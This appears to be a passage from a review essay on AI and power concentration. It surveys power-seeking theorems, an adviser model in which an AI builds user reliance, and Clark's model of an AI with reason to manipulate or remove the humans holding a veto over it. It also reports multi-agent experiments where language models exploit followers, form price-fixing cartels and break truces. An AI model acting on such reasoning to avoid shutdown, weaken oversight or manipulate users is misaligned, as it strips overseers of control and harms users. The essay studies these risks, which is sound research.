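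Carvalho makes the rest of the case without a formal model. If the best AI stays expensive, Carvalho expects its developers to merge with the security state, gain exemptions from ordinary law and buy up industries such as energy and logistics. They could coerce a foreign country by withdrawing AI labour from it, much as a union calls a strike. As workers lost their jobs, income tax revenue would dwindle and the government would have to negotiate new taxes with the AI sector, giving the sector a say in what the state could pay for. Carvalho acknowledges that cheap and widely available AI would weaken this part of the argument.

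The political part of the argument, that AI would weaken the threat of revolts and strikes, does not depend on AI being expensive. Rich families might even leave the market. A family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would grow its food and run its household. If the family paid no wages and sold nothing, the government would have little to tax.

Elites who sell to the public have a reason to keep people able to buy. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, examines how automation could cause an economic decline that hurts owners of capital as well as workers. Owners who feared such a decline might support redistribution even without a threat of revolt. Carvalho's self-sufficient families would lack this motive because they would not need customers.

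The best evidence in the essay concerns repression. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases reduce later unrest. The political scientist Boix also thinks AI seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress. This evidence supports the assumption that AI makes repression easier, but it doesn't show that elites in established democracies would use AI to take away rights.

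Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho expects people to train less for work that AI may take over. AI could then replace more of the next generation even if it did not improve. The essay doesn't estimate how fast this would happen, so the decline in human skills could be modest or end in collapse.

Among other remedies, Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens did for many offices. This might make influence harder to buy, because nobody would know before the draw which people to court. In the 2008 model, that would correspond to a lower $\phi$.

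### Constitutions that vote on themselves

A group can also concentrate power through its own voting procedure. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) studies groups that use their current voting rule to decide whether to replace it. Each member wants future decisions to match their preferences as often as possible. A rule is self-maintaining if no proposal to replace it can pass.

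Suppose five people decide by majority and each person's view on any question is an independent coin flip. Each person gets the outcome they want 68.75 per cent of the time. Three of them now propose that only they should vote, again by majority. Under this proposal, the three would get their way 75 per cent of the time, and the other two 50 per cent. The proposal passes by three votes to two under the existing majority rule, and the other two lose their votes.

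Two of the remaining three could then propose that decisions require only their joint consent. Their success rates would stay at 75 per cent, so they would be indifferent, but the change would pass if they supported it. A dictator always gets the preferred outcome and would veto any new rule that could change that. Gafni proves that dictatorship is the only self-maintaining rule if views are coin flips and indifferent voters may vote either way. The theorem covers rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous group always gets what it wants.

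Small oligarchies survive under different assumptions. Suppose indifferent voters always keep the current rule, and the rule must survive whatever the members jointly believe about future votes. Among rules that give each voter a weight, the rules that survive are exactly those where no minimal winning coalition (one that needs every member to pass a proposal) has more than two members. Majority voting among three people is one example. Two such allies never both gain from a new rule, because they already get their way when they agree, and when they disagree, any change that helps one hurts the other.

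These results depend on what people may propose. Gafni contrasts them with a theorem by Barbera and Jackson that requires every rule to treat all voters alike. If the group uses the same rule to make decisions and to amend the constitution, simple majority is then the only stable rule. Making equal votes unamendable might therefore protect democracy. Gafni doubts that a separate procedure for constitutional change gives much protection, because a majority that controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers could make the procedure meaningless.

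The basic results also assume short-sighted voters. In the example, the third member of the trio might refuse to exclude the first two people after realising who would be next. Gafni shows that such foresight can preserve a rule that short-sighted voters would replace. If a rule only has to survive under at least one shared belief about future votes, rather than under every such belief, every reasonable rule qualifies.

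In another extension, members also care about making correct decisions, which gives them a reason to include more people. When each person's judgement is better, a smaller oligarchy can preserve itself, because a few people with good judgement gain less from consulting others. If AI advisers made everyone better informed, they could therefore weaken one reason for sharing power.

The theorems identify rules that a group would not vote to replace, not rules that it will eventually adopt. If members' views are coin flips and indifferent members vote arbitrarily, a group could switch for ever between majority voting among three people and requiring two of them to both consent. Self-maintenance is also different from lock-in, a distribution of power that nobody can reverse in practice. Gafni is mainly interested in online organisations whose rules run as software on a blockchain, where members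 may have no way to change the rules except by voting. In a state, people without a vote can still strike or revolt, and a dictator can lose the army's support. A self-maintaining dictatorship would come much closer to lock-in if AI removed those threats.

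## Theorems about optimising agents that seek power

Several of the models above assume that an AI system would find power useful whatever its goal. This assumption comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal, from curing cancer to fetching coffee, will usually do better if it stays switched on and has more resources. Stephen Omohundro set out this idea in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a formal version of part of it.

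### Power as the average value of one's options

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. The world is in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each next state. A reward function $R$ assigns a reward to every state, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy for $R$ earns the highest possible expected discounted total from state $s$, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.

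A state gives the agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The expectation averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average per step.

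Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads to a single final state, such as being switched off, while the right branch lets the agent choose among three other final states. The agent is so patient that only the reward of the final state matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the left branch gives a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward, and the right branch gives 3/4, the average of the largest of three. Going right is also optimal for three quarters of reward functions, because each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best.

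The three-to-one ratio doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways, and only six of those put the highest reward on the left. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two branches lead to separate parts of the world, and the larger one contains a relabelled copy of everything the smaller one offers. Each assignment of rewards that favours the smaller branch can then be paired with one that favours the larger, made by swapping some of the rewards, so at least as many assignments favour the larger branch as the smaller.

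This matters for AI because being switched off usually counts as one final state, while an AI that stays on can still reach many others. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads to the "game over" screen. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, a patient optimal player avoids the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The example only works if the agent is patient. An agent that cares only about the next step compares one state on the left with one on the right, so it is equally likely to prefer either. Patience makes power more attractive here, although it led towards equality in the contest models.

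The theorem is also less circular than it may seem, because gaining power sometimes means taking a longer route to reward. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that goes north can still reach any of three final states, while an agent that goes north-east can reach only two of them. Going north gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because going north-east leads more directly to the two states that both routes can reach.

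### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In most real tasks, an agent sees only part of the world, and training rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, as Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable*. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, but the resulting system need not pursue reward.

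Later work relaxes the assumption that the agent acts optimally. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those whose behaviour changes when someone gives them a different goal. If the agent at the fork picks its best final state only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between the branches, it still goes right 65 per cent of the time, averaged over all assignments of rewards. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramár considered all the goals that would have produced good behaviour in training, and argued that a system that had learned one of them would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that training gives the system such a goal.

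Counting goals is harder to defend. It gives every assignment of rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose rewards at random. If they always put the highest reward on the left branch, every optimal agent would go left, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

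### Useful goals and pursued goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An argument for catastrophe must also show that AI systems would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

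Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If the left branch now has ten final states and the right has three, ten thirteenths of reward assignments favour going left. One could reply that no sensible agent cares which sheep it counts. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it means that one can't predict anything from the number of states without knowing which differences matter to the agent.

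Swapping rewards can also produce agents that nobody is likely to build. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the values were swapped. But moral learning makes the swapped values improbable, so this person's honesty isn't just luck. Thorstad thinks the same could hold for AI that learns from human writing, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is evidence of moral understanding, but not of how a system would behave if it could gain real power.

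These objections are convincing reasons not to read "most reward functions" as a probability, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Tarsney describes an agent's options in each situation as a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) and compares these sets. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and extends the set in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others and maximises expected utility will choose the larger set. This result doesn't depend on counting goals. Money can expand an agent's options in this way if it improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

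Such choices are rare, though, because most real options close off some possibilities while opening others. When neither set contains the other, the choice can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

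The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt to get it is worth 0. If the agent expects 0.6 from leaving things as they are, it will make the attempt when the chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. If it expects 0.95, it needs a chance above 95 per cent. The chance would be small in a world of many comparable powers, and Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may then predict little. The theory is therefore better at explaining why an actor close to dominance would try to achieve it than how the actor got close.

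An agent could also dislike power for its own sake. Tarsney concedes that the strongest result would then fail, though someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, considers agents with random desires and is more sceptical. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping choices open, but would not put the probability that an agent acts to preserve its own survival above 50%. Gallow also points out that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

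### Why power-seeking agents need not concentrate power

The theorems compare the situations a single agent could be in, not different agents' shares of power. Power in society would therefore not necessarily concentrate even if every AI system sought it. For example, if a new technology doubled everyone's options, every agent would have reason to adopt it, but nobody's share of power would need to change.

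Tarsney illustrates this with a group ordering pizza. Everyone likes the same toppings, but each person is so deferential that they would accept whatever anyone else suggested. By Tarsney's definition, each person has absolute power over the order. Power becomes rivalrous once people want different things and stop deferring to each other.

Rivalry does not guarantee concentration either. Suppose ten agents each hold a tenth of some territory, all want the whole, and each can defend what it has. The theorem about power-seeking could be true of all ten while the division stayed equal. A proof of concentration would also have to show that some agent can outgrow the others and that they cannot stop it. In contest models, whether this happens depends on costs and starting positions.

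Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Older research has simulated groups of such agents, using a different measure of power. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines an agent's empowerment as the most information that its actions can carry to its own later observations. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. At the fork, empowerment is zero bits on the left branch and about 1.6 on the right. Salge and colleagues report that when several agents each maximise their own empowerment, the result can be a zero-sum conflict, high empowerment for everyone, or a standoff in which no agent gains by changing course alone, depending on the scenario.

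In two sets of simulations, how much an agent benefits from another's changes to the world can depend on how similar the two are. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), an agent rearranges its world to increase its own empowerment. A similar agent placed there afterwards gets the same benefit, so a group of selfish agents could improve the world for all its members, as insects do when they build a hive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) compares agents that fly, agents that climb and agents that do neither. Agents usually have less empowerment in a world that another kind has rearranged than in one they have rearranged themselves. Flying agents, for example, clear the blocks out of the central axis.

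None of these agents tries to weaken another. If the result carried over to AI, systems with needs very different from ours could make the world worse for people simply by improving it for themselves. They would also improve it for similar AI systems, so power would not necessarily become concentrated.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the empowerment measure to large groups. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future, with which other agents' actions interfere. When all agents maximise empowerment, the group tends to settle into arrangements in which every agent can still act. This is a counterexample to the claim that optimising for power always concentrates it. But the agents have no outside task and no prize to compete for, and adding a prize could change the outcome.

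An AI that tries to empower people can have mixed effects too. In game experiments that Turner and colleagues cite, an AI that maximised a human player's empowerment behaved helpfully, and one that minimised it behaved like an adversary. Yang and colleagues later found that helping one person in this way can disempower bystanders. So even an assistant that serves its user perfectly could help concentrate power if some users had much better assistants than others.

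### An adviser whose influence grows

Two models from August 2026 treat human influence as a variable that an AI system can change. In Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the AI can only give advice. A person follows the advice a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round this fraction becomes

$$\varepsilon' = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon),$$

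where $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades and $\eta$ measures how much the latest message encourages it. Flattering messages, for instance, have a high $\eta$.

Oberman measures the person's power by the outcome they can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends. Suppose the person values a hard task at 1 and an easy one at 0, and would always choose the hard task when deciding independently. A hostile adviser could always recommend the easy task, so the person can guarantee only $1-\varepsilon$ per round. More generally, Oberman proves that greater influence never increases this power and can reduce it. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, and that the person's independent choices make no use of the advice. The model therefore excludes someone who learns from the advice without obeying it.

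The adviser can seek influence without being hostile, because it maximises the user's approval and the model assumes that people who rely on it more also rate it more highly. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, building reliance in the first round lowers approval by 0.1 units in that round and raises $\varepsilon$ from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units in every later round. Each round's approval counts 95 per cent as much as the previous round's. The later gains total 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so building reliance raises total approval only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds.

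If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the same adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds and stops at an influence of about 47 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, it continues for about 230 rounds and reaches 90 per cent. The adviser would never sacrifice helpfulness to gain influence without the link between reliance and approval, which Oberman assumes but does not estimate.

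Tests at launch offer little protection, because the adviser can increase its influence afterwards. An outside cap on influence limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make people rely on it. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice people have already followed.

Influence helps the adviser gain approval, which in turn helps it gain more influence, but the model lacks the runaway feedback that drives cumulative advantage. Each message that builds reliance adds less influence as $\varepsilon$ rises. If two advisers start with 10 and 50 per cent influence over their respective users and build reliance equally hard, the gap between them shrinks. The model describes one person losing power to one adviser, so whether power becomes concentrated also depends on who controls the advisers. If a billion people relied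 on systems that one company controlled, their small losses of independence would add up to a large gain for that company. They could lose just as much to many independent advisers without anyone becoming dominant.

### A human veto as a cost

Clark's model concerns people's ability to stop or redirect an AI system. If the system would achieve $X^*$ without interference, its expected achievement with human oversight is

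$$X^* - vL,$$

where $v$ is the chance that people use their veto and $L$ is the average loss when they do. With $X^* = 100$, $v = 5$ per cent and $L = 60$, the veto costs the system 3 units. This holds for almost any goal that requires the system to keep running for some time, and it does not depend on counting goals. Clark therefore avoids the main objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues.

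The result assumes what Clark calls settledness, meaning that the system sees no corrective value in human intervention, either as evidence about its goal or as a way to catch its own mistakes. If it expected oversight to prevent mistakes that would lose it 4 units, removing the veto would leave it 1 unit worse off. Clark concedes that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are, and that nobody has tested whether AI systems regard their own competence as settled.

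A settled system could remove the people who hold the veto, make itself indispensable, influence how they use the veto, or comply. A goal that requires human welfare rules out destroying humanity, but not necessarily manipulating the few people who oversee the system. Suppose 1,000 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion, and manipulation destroys all the welfare of those 1,000. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the total falls by about one part in 8 million. The system would accept this loss for even a tiny improvement in its chances of achieving the goal.

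For harm to the manipulated overseers to deter manipulation by itself, the share of the population that holds the veto must be at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulation would recover. If manipulation recovered 1 per cent, about 80 million people would have to hold the veto. This calculation assumes that the goal's maximum value equals the population's total welfare, which Clark stipulates without evidence. It also assumes that manipulation harms only the manipulated overseers. The calculation understates the deterrent if living under unaccountable power harms everyone, or if the system treats people's autonomy as a limit it may not cross.

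The weaker the veto gets, the less incentive a system has to weaken it further. In the numerical example, if an influence campaign is sure to work but lowers the system's payoff by 1 unit, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of a veto falls below about 1.7 per cent. A small chance of a veto can therefore remain, though it may be too small to protect anyone. A system that already behaves well may face so little risk of a veto that compliance is its best option from the start.

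A weakened veto could benefit either the AI or the company or government that controls it. Spreading the veto across independent institutions would make either outcome harder to achieve, provided that each institution could use the veto alone and the AI could not influence them all in the same way.

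## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can test some of these ideas by having several AI agents play a game and recording what each agent ends up with. The agents are nearly always language models. The results depend heavily on the rules, especially on which agents start with power and whether the others can escape it.

### A boss, a king and a king who can lie

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies how AI agents use power that an experimenter gives them. Four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round the agents take money from the pool, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Together they can take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses and the game ends. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Taking another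 $3 thus earns an agent $1 but costs each of the four agents $0.75, so in that round the taker gains $0.25 and the group as a whole loses $2.

Borah runs the game under four conditions:

- In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time and can take at most $30 each.
- A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what three workers took.
- A king also chooses last, and can take everything that three peasants left.
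- A king who can lie also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement can be false.

The equality measure is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total payoffs:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n \sum_i R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is the total payoff of agent $i$ and $n$ is the number of agents. It equals 1 if everyone earns the same. With four agents it cannot fall below 0.25, which means that one agent earned everything.

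The table gives averages for six models, with five runs per model in each condition:

| Condition | Fall in equality (%) | Leader's take (% of what the others left) | Runs that lasted 12 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal game | – | – | 90 |
| Boss | 4.1 | 31 | 47 |
| King | 10.2 | 56 | 23 |
| King who can lie | 20.5 | 65 | 13 |

(Averaging the individual models' falls gives about 11 per cent for the king, not 10.2.) The falls are larger, at 4.3, 14.6 and 28.6 per cent, when five more models are included.

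The averages don't show how much the models differed. When the king could lie, equality was 0.963 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but 0.25 for Grok-4.1, whose king took the whole pool in the first round. As an ordinary king, Gemini-3.1-Flash took 15 per cent of what the peasants left, while Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B took all of it. In an earlier experiment with people, 19 kings took an average of $18.16. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round as king and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60.

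The equality measure understates how unevenly agents take from the pool, because everyone earns the same amount from what is left. If three workers take $9 each and the boss takes $30, which is roughly what happened with GPT-5, equality is still 0.94 even though the boss takes more than three times as much as each worker.

Many of the kings were also poor optimisers. Suppose the peasants take $12 each in every round, leaving $84. A king who takes all of it in the first round earns $28, and the game ends. A king who takes $24 in each of the first 11 rounds and everything in the last earns $281. Equality is 0.55 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so a selfish king who planned ahead would leave payoffs more equal. This fits the contest models, where patience also favours equality.

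Borah assigned the leader's power at the start, and no agent could gain or lose it, so the experiment shows how these models use power, not whether power concentrates on its own. It also gives some evidence that the rules matter more than the role-play. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, the two models tested behaved almost the same as before. Limiting the leader to $30 a round made the pool last 8.2 rounds on average instead of 4.5.

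The leader's values also matter. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports results for groups of eight agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Equality was 0.97 under a permanent leader with a cooperative personality and 0.73 under one with a competitive personality. None of the groups with competitive leaders survived. Groups that elected their leaders scored 0.90 for equality.

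### When followers can leave

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) lets leaders emerge among thirty copies of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller version of GPT-6. Each copy can act alone at a cost of 1 per round or join a group that splits this cost. Followers lose 0.6 per round by giving up control to the group's leader, and the leader can exploit any of them by taking another 0.4. Membership lasts five rounds at a time, after which exploited followers must leave. Any agent without a group can offer to lead a new one.

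Each member bears a lower cost in a larger group, but the leader has less reason to behave well. Losing a member raises the leader's own cost per round from 0.33 to 0.50 in a group of three, but only from 0.10 to 0.11 in a group of ten. With these numbers, the threat of permanently losing a follower deters exploitation only in groups of up to seven. The 30 agents would therefore need at least five groups for all of them to have a well-behaved leader.

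The experiment had ten runs, each with 20 periods of five rounds. In five runs, all 30 agents started under one leader, and in the other five they started independent. Neither start produced a lasting single ruler. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, leaders exploited their followers, the followers left, and new groups formed. At least two groups of three to seven members coexisted in 55 per cent of periods when agents started under one leader and in 62 per cent when they started independent.

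Leaders still received 92 per cent of the gains from cooperation when agents started independent and 104 per cent when they started under one leader. In the second case, followers as a group did worse than if they had all acted alone. Power can therefore be divided among several leaders without the other agents gaining much.

Two of the rules help prevent a single ruler. Exploited followers have to leave, and leaders cannot use what they take to attract followers or stop them from leaving. The feedback that drives the models of cumulative advantage is therefore mostly missing.

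Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna had faced as leader. Sol chose to exploit additional followers in 42 per cent of 1,988 cases, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. In its explanations, Sol more often expected to replace the followers it lost. Sol's choices did not affect the game, so it is unclear whether Sol would have gained more power than Luna or driven its followers away.

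*Artificial Leviathan* (2024), an older experiment, did end with one ruler. Agents could rob each other, and an agent could agree to obey another during a robbery. They were often in conflict at first, but eventually everyone obeyed the same agent, directly or through a chain of superiors. This shows that language models can build a hierarchy that nobody assigned, at least when the rules let agents escape conflict by submitting.

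*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents more freedom. Twenty-five GPT-4o agents start with nearly equal resources, work in three factories, and can attack each other, give resources away or merge factories. The experimenters change how much the agents care about particular values. The population collapsed when they made agents less benevolent, and stayed low when they made agents value power more. They also track inequality, but their main outcome is how many agents survive. That number does not settle whether power became concentrated, because a small surviving population could be equal or unequal.

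### Influence and popularity

Agents can also gain unequal influence without competing for resources. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 identical agents working together on coding, planning and other tasks, with five runs per set-up. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of participating agents did about 34 per cent of the work. The top tenth would do about 16 per cent by chance alone if contributions were spread randomly and averaged ten per agent.

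However, Venkatesh and Cui also found direct evidence of cumulative advantage. Agents were more likely to build on ideas that had already attracted attention, even when every agent could communicate with every other, so the effect did not depend on giving one agent a central position. But the agents had nothing to gain at each other's expense, and doing more of the work did not let an agent get its way in a conflict, so their influence is at most a possible source of power.

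AI agents acting as customers can concentrate power among their suppliers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that language models choosing a freight company all favoured the same one on the first day because they had the same preferences. Demand spread to other companies within days because each could carry only a limited amount. Showing the agents more companies to choose from increased average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43, while telling them each company's capacity reduced it by 0.15.

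Copying can have a similar effect. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes 13 populations of language models choosing among 48 songs. The Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.45 when agents chose independently and 0.79 when they were strongly exposed to others' choices. This concentration came from selection by the agents, without any optimisation by the winning songs.

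### Companies run by AI

In many experiments, language models set prices for competing firms. Prices above the competitive level move money from customers to firms, but they don't necessarily concentrate power among the firms. If two identical firms both charge the monopoly price, each still has half the market.

In a small pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents set prices in five markets for 30 periods. They settled near the monopoly price in three markets and charged more than that in the other two. Replacing both agents ended the collusion, but only because the new agents also started above the monopoly price.

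Other set-ups produced little or no collusion. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that some markets approach monopoly prices while others settle at the competitive equilibrium, depending partly on how agents see past prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds less collusion in a four-firm market when Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek each ran one firm than, on average, when one model ran all four. Experiments with identical agents may therefore exaggerate how easily real companies' AI systems would collude.

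Firms can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms make two goods for 50 rounds, and each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than the other firm can. In all ten runs, each firm came to dominate production of the good it could make more cheaply. If each firm makes 80 units of that good and 5 of the other, the effective number of producers is about 1.1 for each good, but the firms have equal shares of total output. Whether power has concentrated therefore depends on whether it is measured for each good or across the whole economy.

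In one experiment in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a language model chose how much to produce and invest over 100 periods against a rival that always played the equilibrium strategy. The model gradually moved to the equilibrium too, and investment did not produce a dominant firm.

Andon Labs runs longer simulations, in which AI agents manage competing vending-machine businesses. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a related business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This plan is closer to seeking power than price-fixing is, because it would give one firm control over another.

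Claude Opus 5's aggressive tactics did not lead to dominance when it competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a vending test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. But TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. The effective number of actors, based on these balances, was 2.7, where 3 would mean that all three held equal amounts.

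### What a better experiment would need

None of these experiments has all the features needed to test whether optimisation concentrates power. In some runs, agents should start almost equal, with small random differences, because exact equality can persist even when it is unstable. Other runs should start with one dominant agent, as half of those in *The Delegation Dilemma* did. If the two kinds of run ended differently under the same rules, there would be more than one stable state. Researchers could then try more starting points to map each state's basin of attraction, as Papazyan did in simulations.

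Agents also need a way to invest in power, by spending what they win on things that help them win later, such as more computing power, defences or followers. They should have other ways to spend it too, or the experimenter will have decided in advance that they compete for power. Displaying rankings and follower counts can create a similar problem. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) acknowledges that doing so may have produced the hierarchy it observed.

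Some runs should use identical models, to test whether feedback alone can make a lucky agent dominant. Others should mix strong and weak models, to measure how much more capable an agent must be for its lead to keep growing. The models should swap starting positions between runs, so that researchers do not mistake a good position for a capable model.

The experimenter should also be able to change the redistribution rate, for example by taxing resources and sharing the proceeds equally. They could raise the rate until a dominant agent loses its position, then lower it until one emerges again. This would show whether concentration is harder to undo than to prevent, as in the earlier ten-actor example.

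Finally, experiments need long enough runs, and enough of them. The sessions in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* had 9 to 25 agents and lasted about an hour, which was too short to tell how inequality would develop. In the game for power, a small lead among 30 equally belligerent actors grows by only about 2 per cent in 20 steps, so equality would wrongly look stable in a run of that length. The number of runs matters because, if no lasting ruler emerges in ten runs, the true chance of one emerging in any run could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 5 per cent would take 59 runs without a lasting ruler.

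## What present-day and historical data show

Models of cumulative advantage predict that leads widen over time. Testing this requires figures from at least two dates, but many of the best-known figures about AI come from only one. A firm with 90 per cent of a market on a single date may be gaining, holding or losing share.

### Changes of leader

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on coding, science and other tests into one score. First place passed from one company to another at least five times in 2026. OpenAI held it when the year began (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*). Anthropic then took it (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), followed by Google (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Anthropic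 was first again by June. Google regained first place on 28 October (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*) and lost it to Anthropic in November.

The table gives each leading company's best score on four dates. The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the September scores from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the October scores from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Anthropic's November score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI's follows from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Google's comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

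| Date (2026) | First | Second | Third | Gap, first to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Anthropic, 60 | OpenAI, 59 | Moonshot AI, 57 | 3 |
| 1 September | Anthropic, 66 | OpenAI, 61 | SpaceXAI, 61 | 5 |
| 28 October | Google, 59 | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 | 2 |
| 18 November | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, about 62 | Google, 61 | 4 |

Scores in different rows are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis keeps making its tests harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 when it led the index early in the year, but only 30 in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from late September. Even so, the gap between first and third place has not grown steadily. Four months is a short record, but a lead that doubled every month would probably be visible in it.

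Google is the clearest case of a laggard catching up. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) ranked Google's best model tenth on 3 September, and SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* put the company's odds of returning to the frontier at zero, but Google was in first place eight weeks after the Fortune article.

This should not have happened if a company's rank determined its growth. But Google had lost its rank without losing its resources, and a company that rich can withstand being behind for a few months. SemiAnalysis blamed Google's decline on departing researchers and poor allocation of computing power, and expected Google's cloud business to grow faster. The episode is good evidence that a lead in models can disappear quickly, but weak evidence about whether a lead in money or computing power can.

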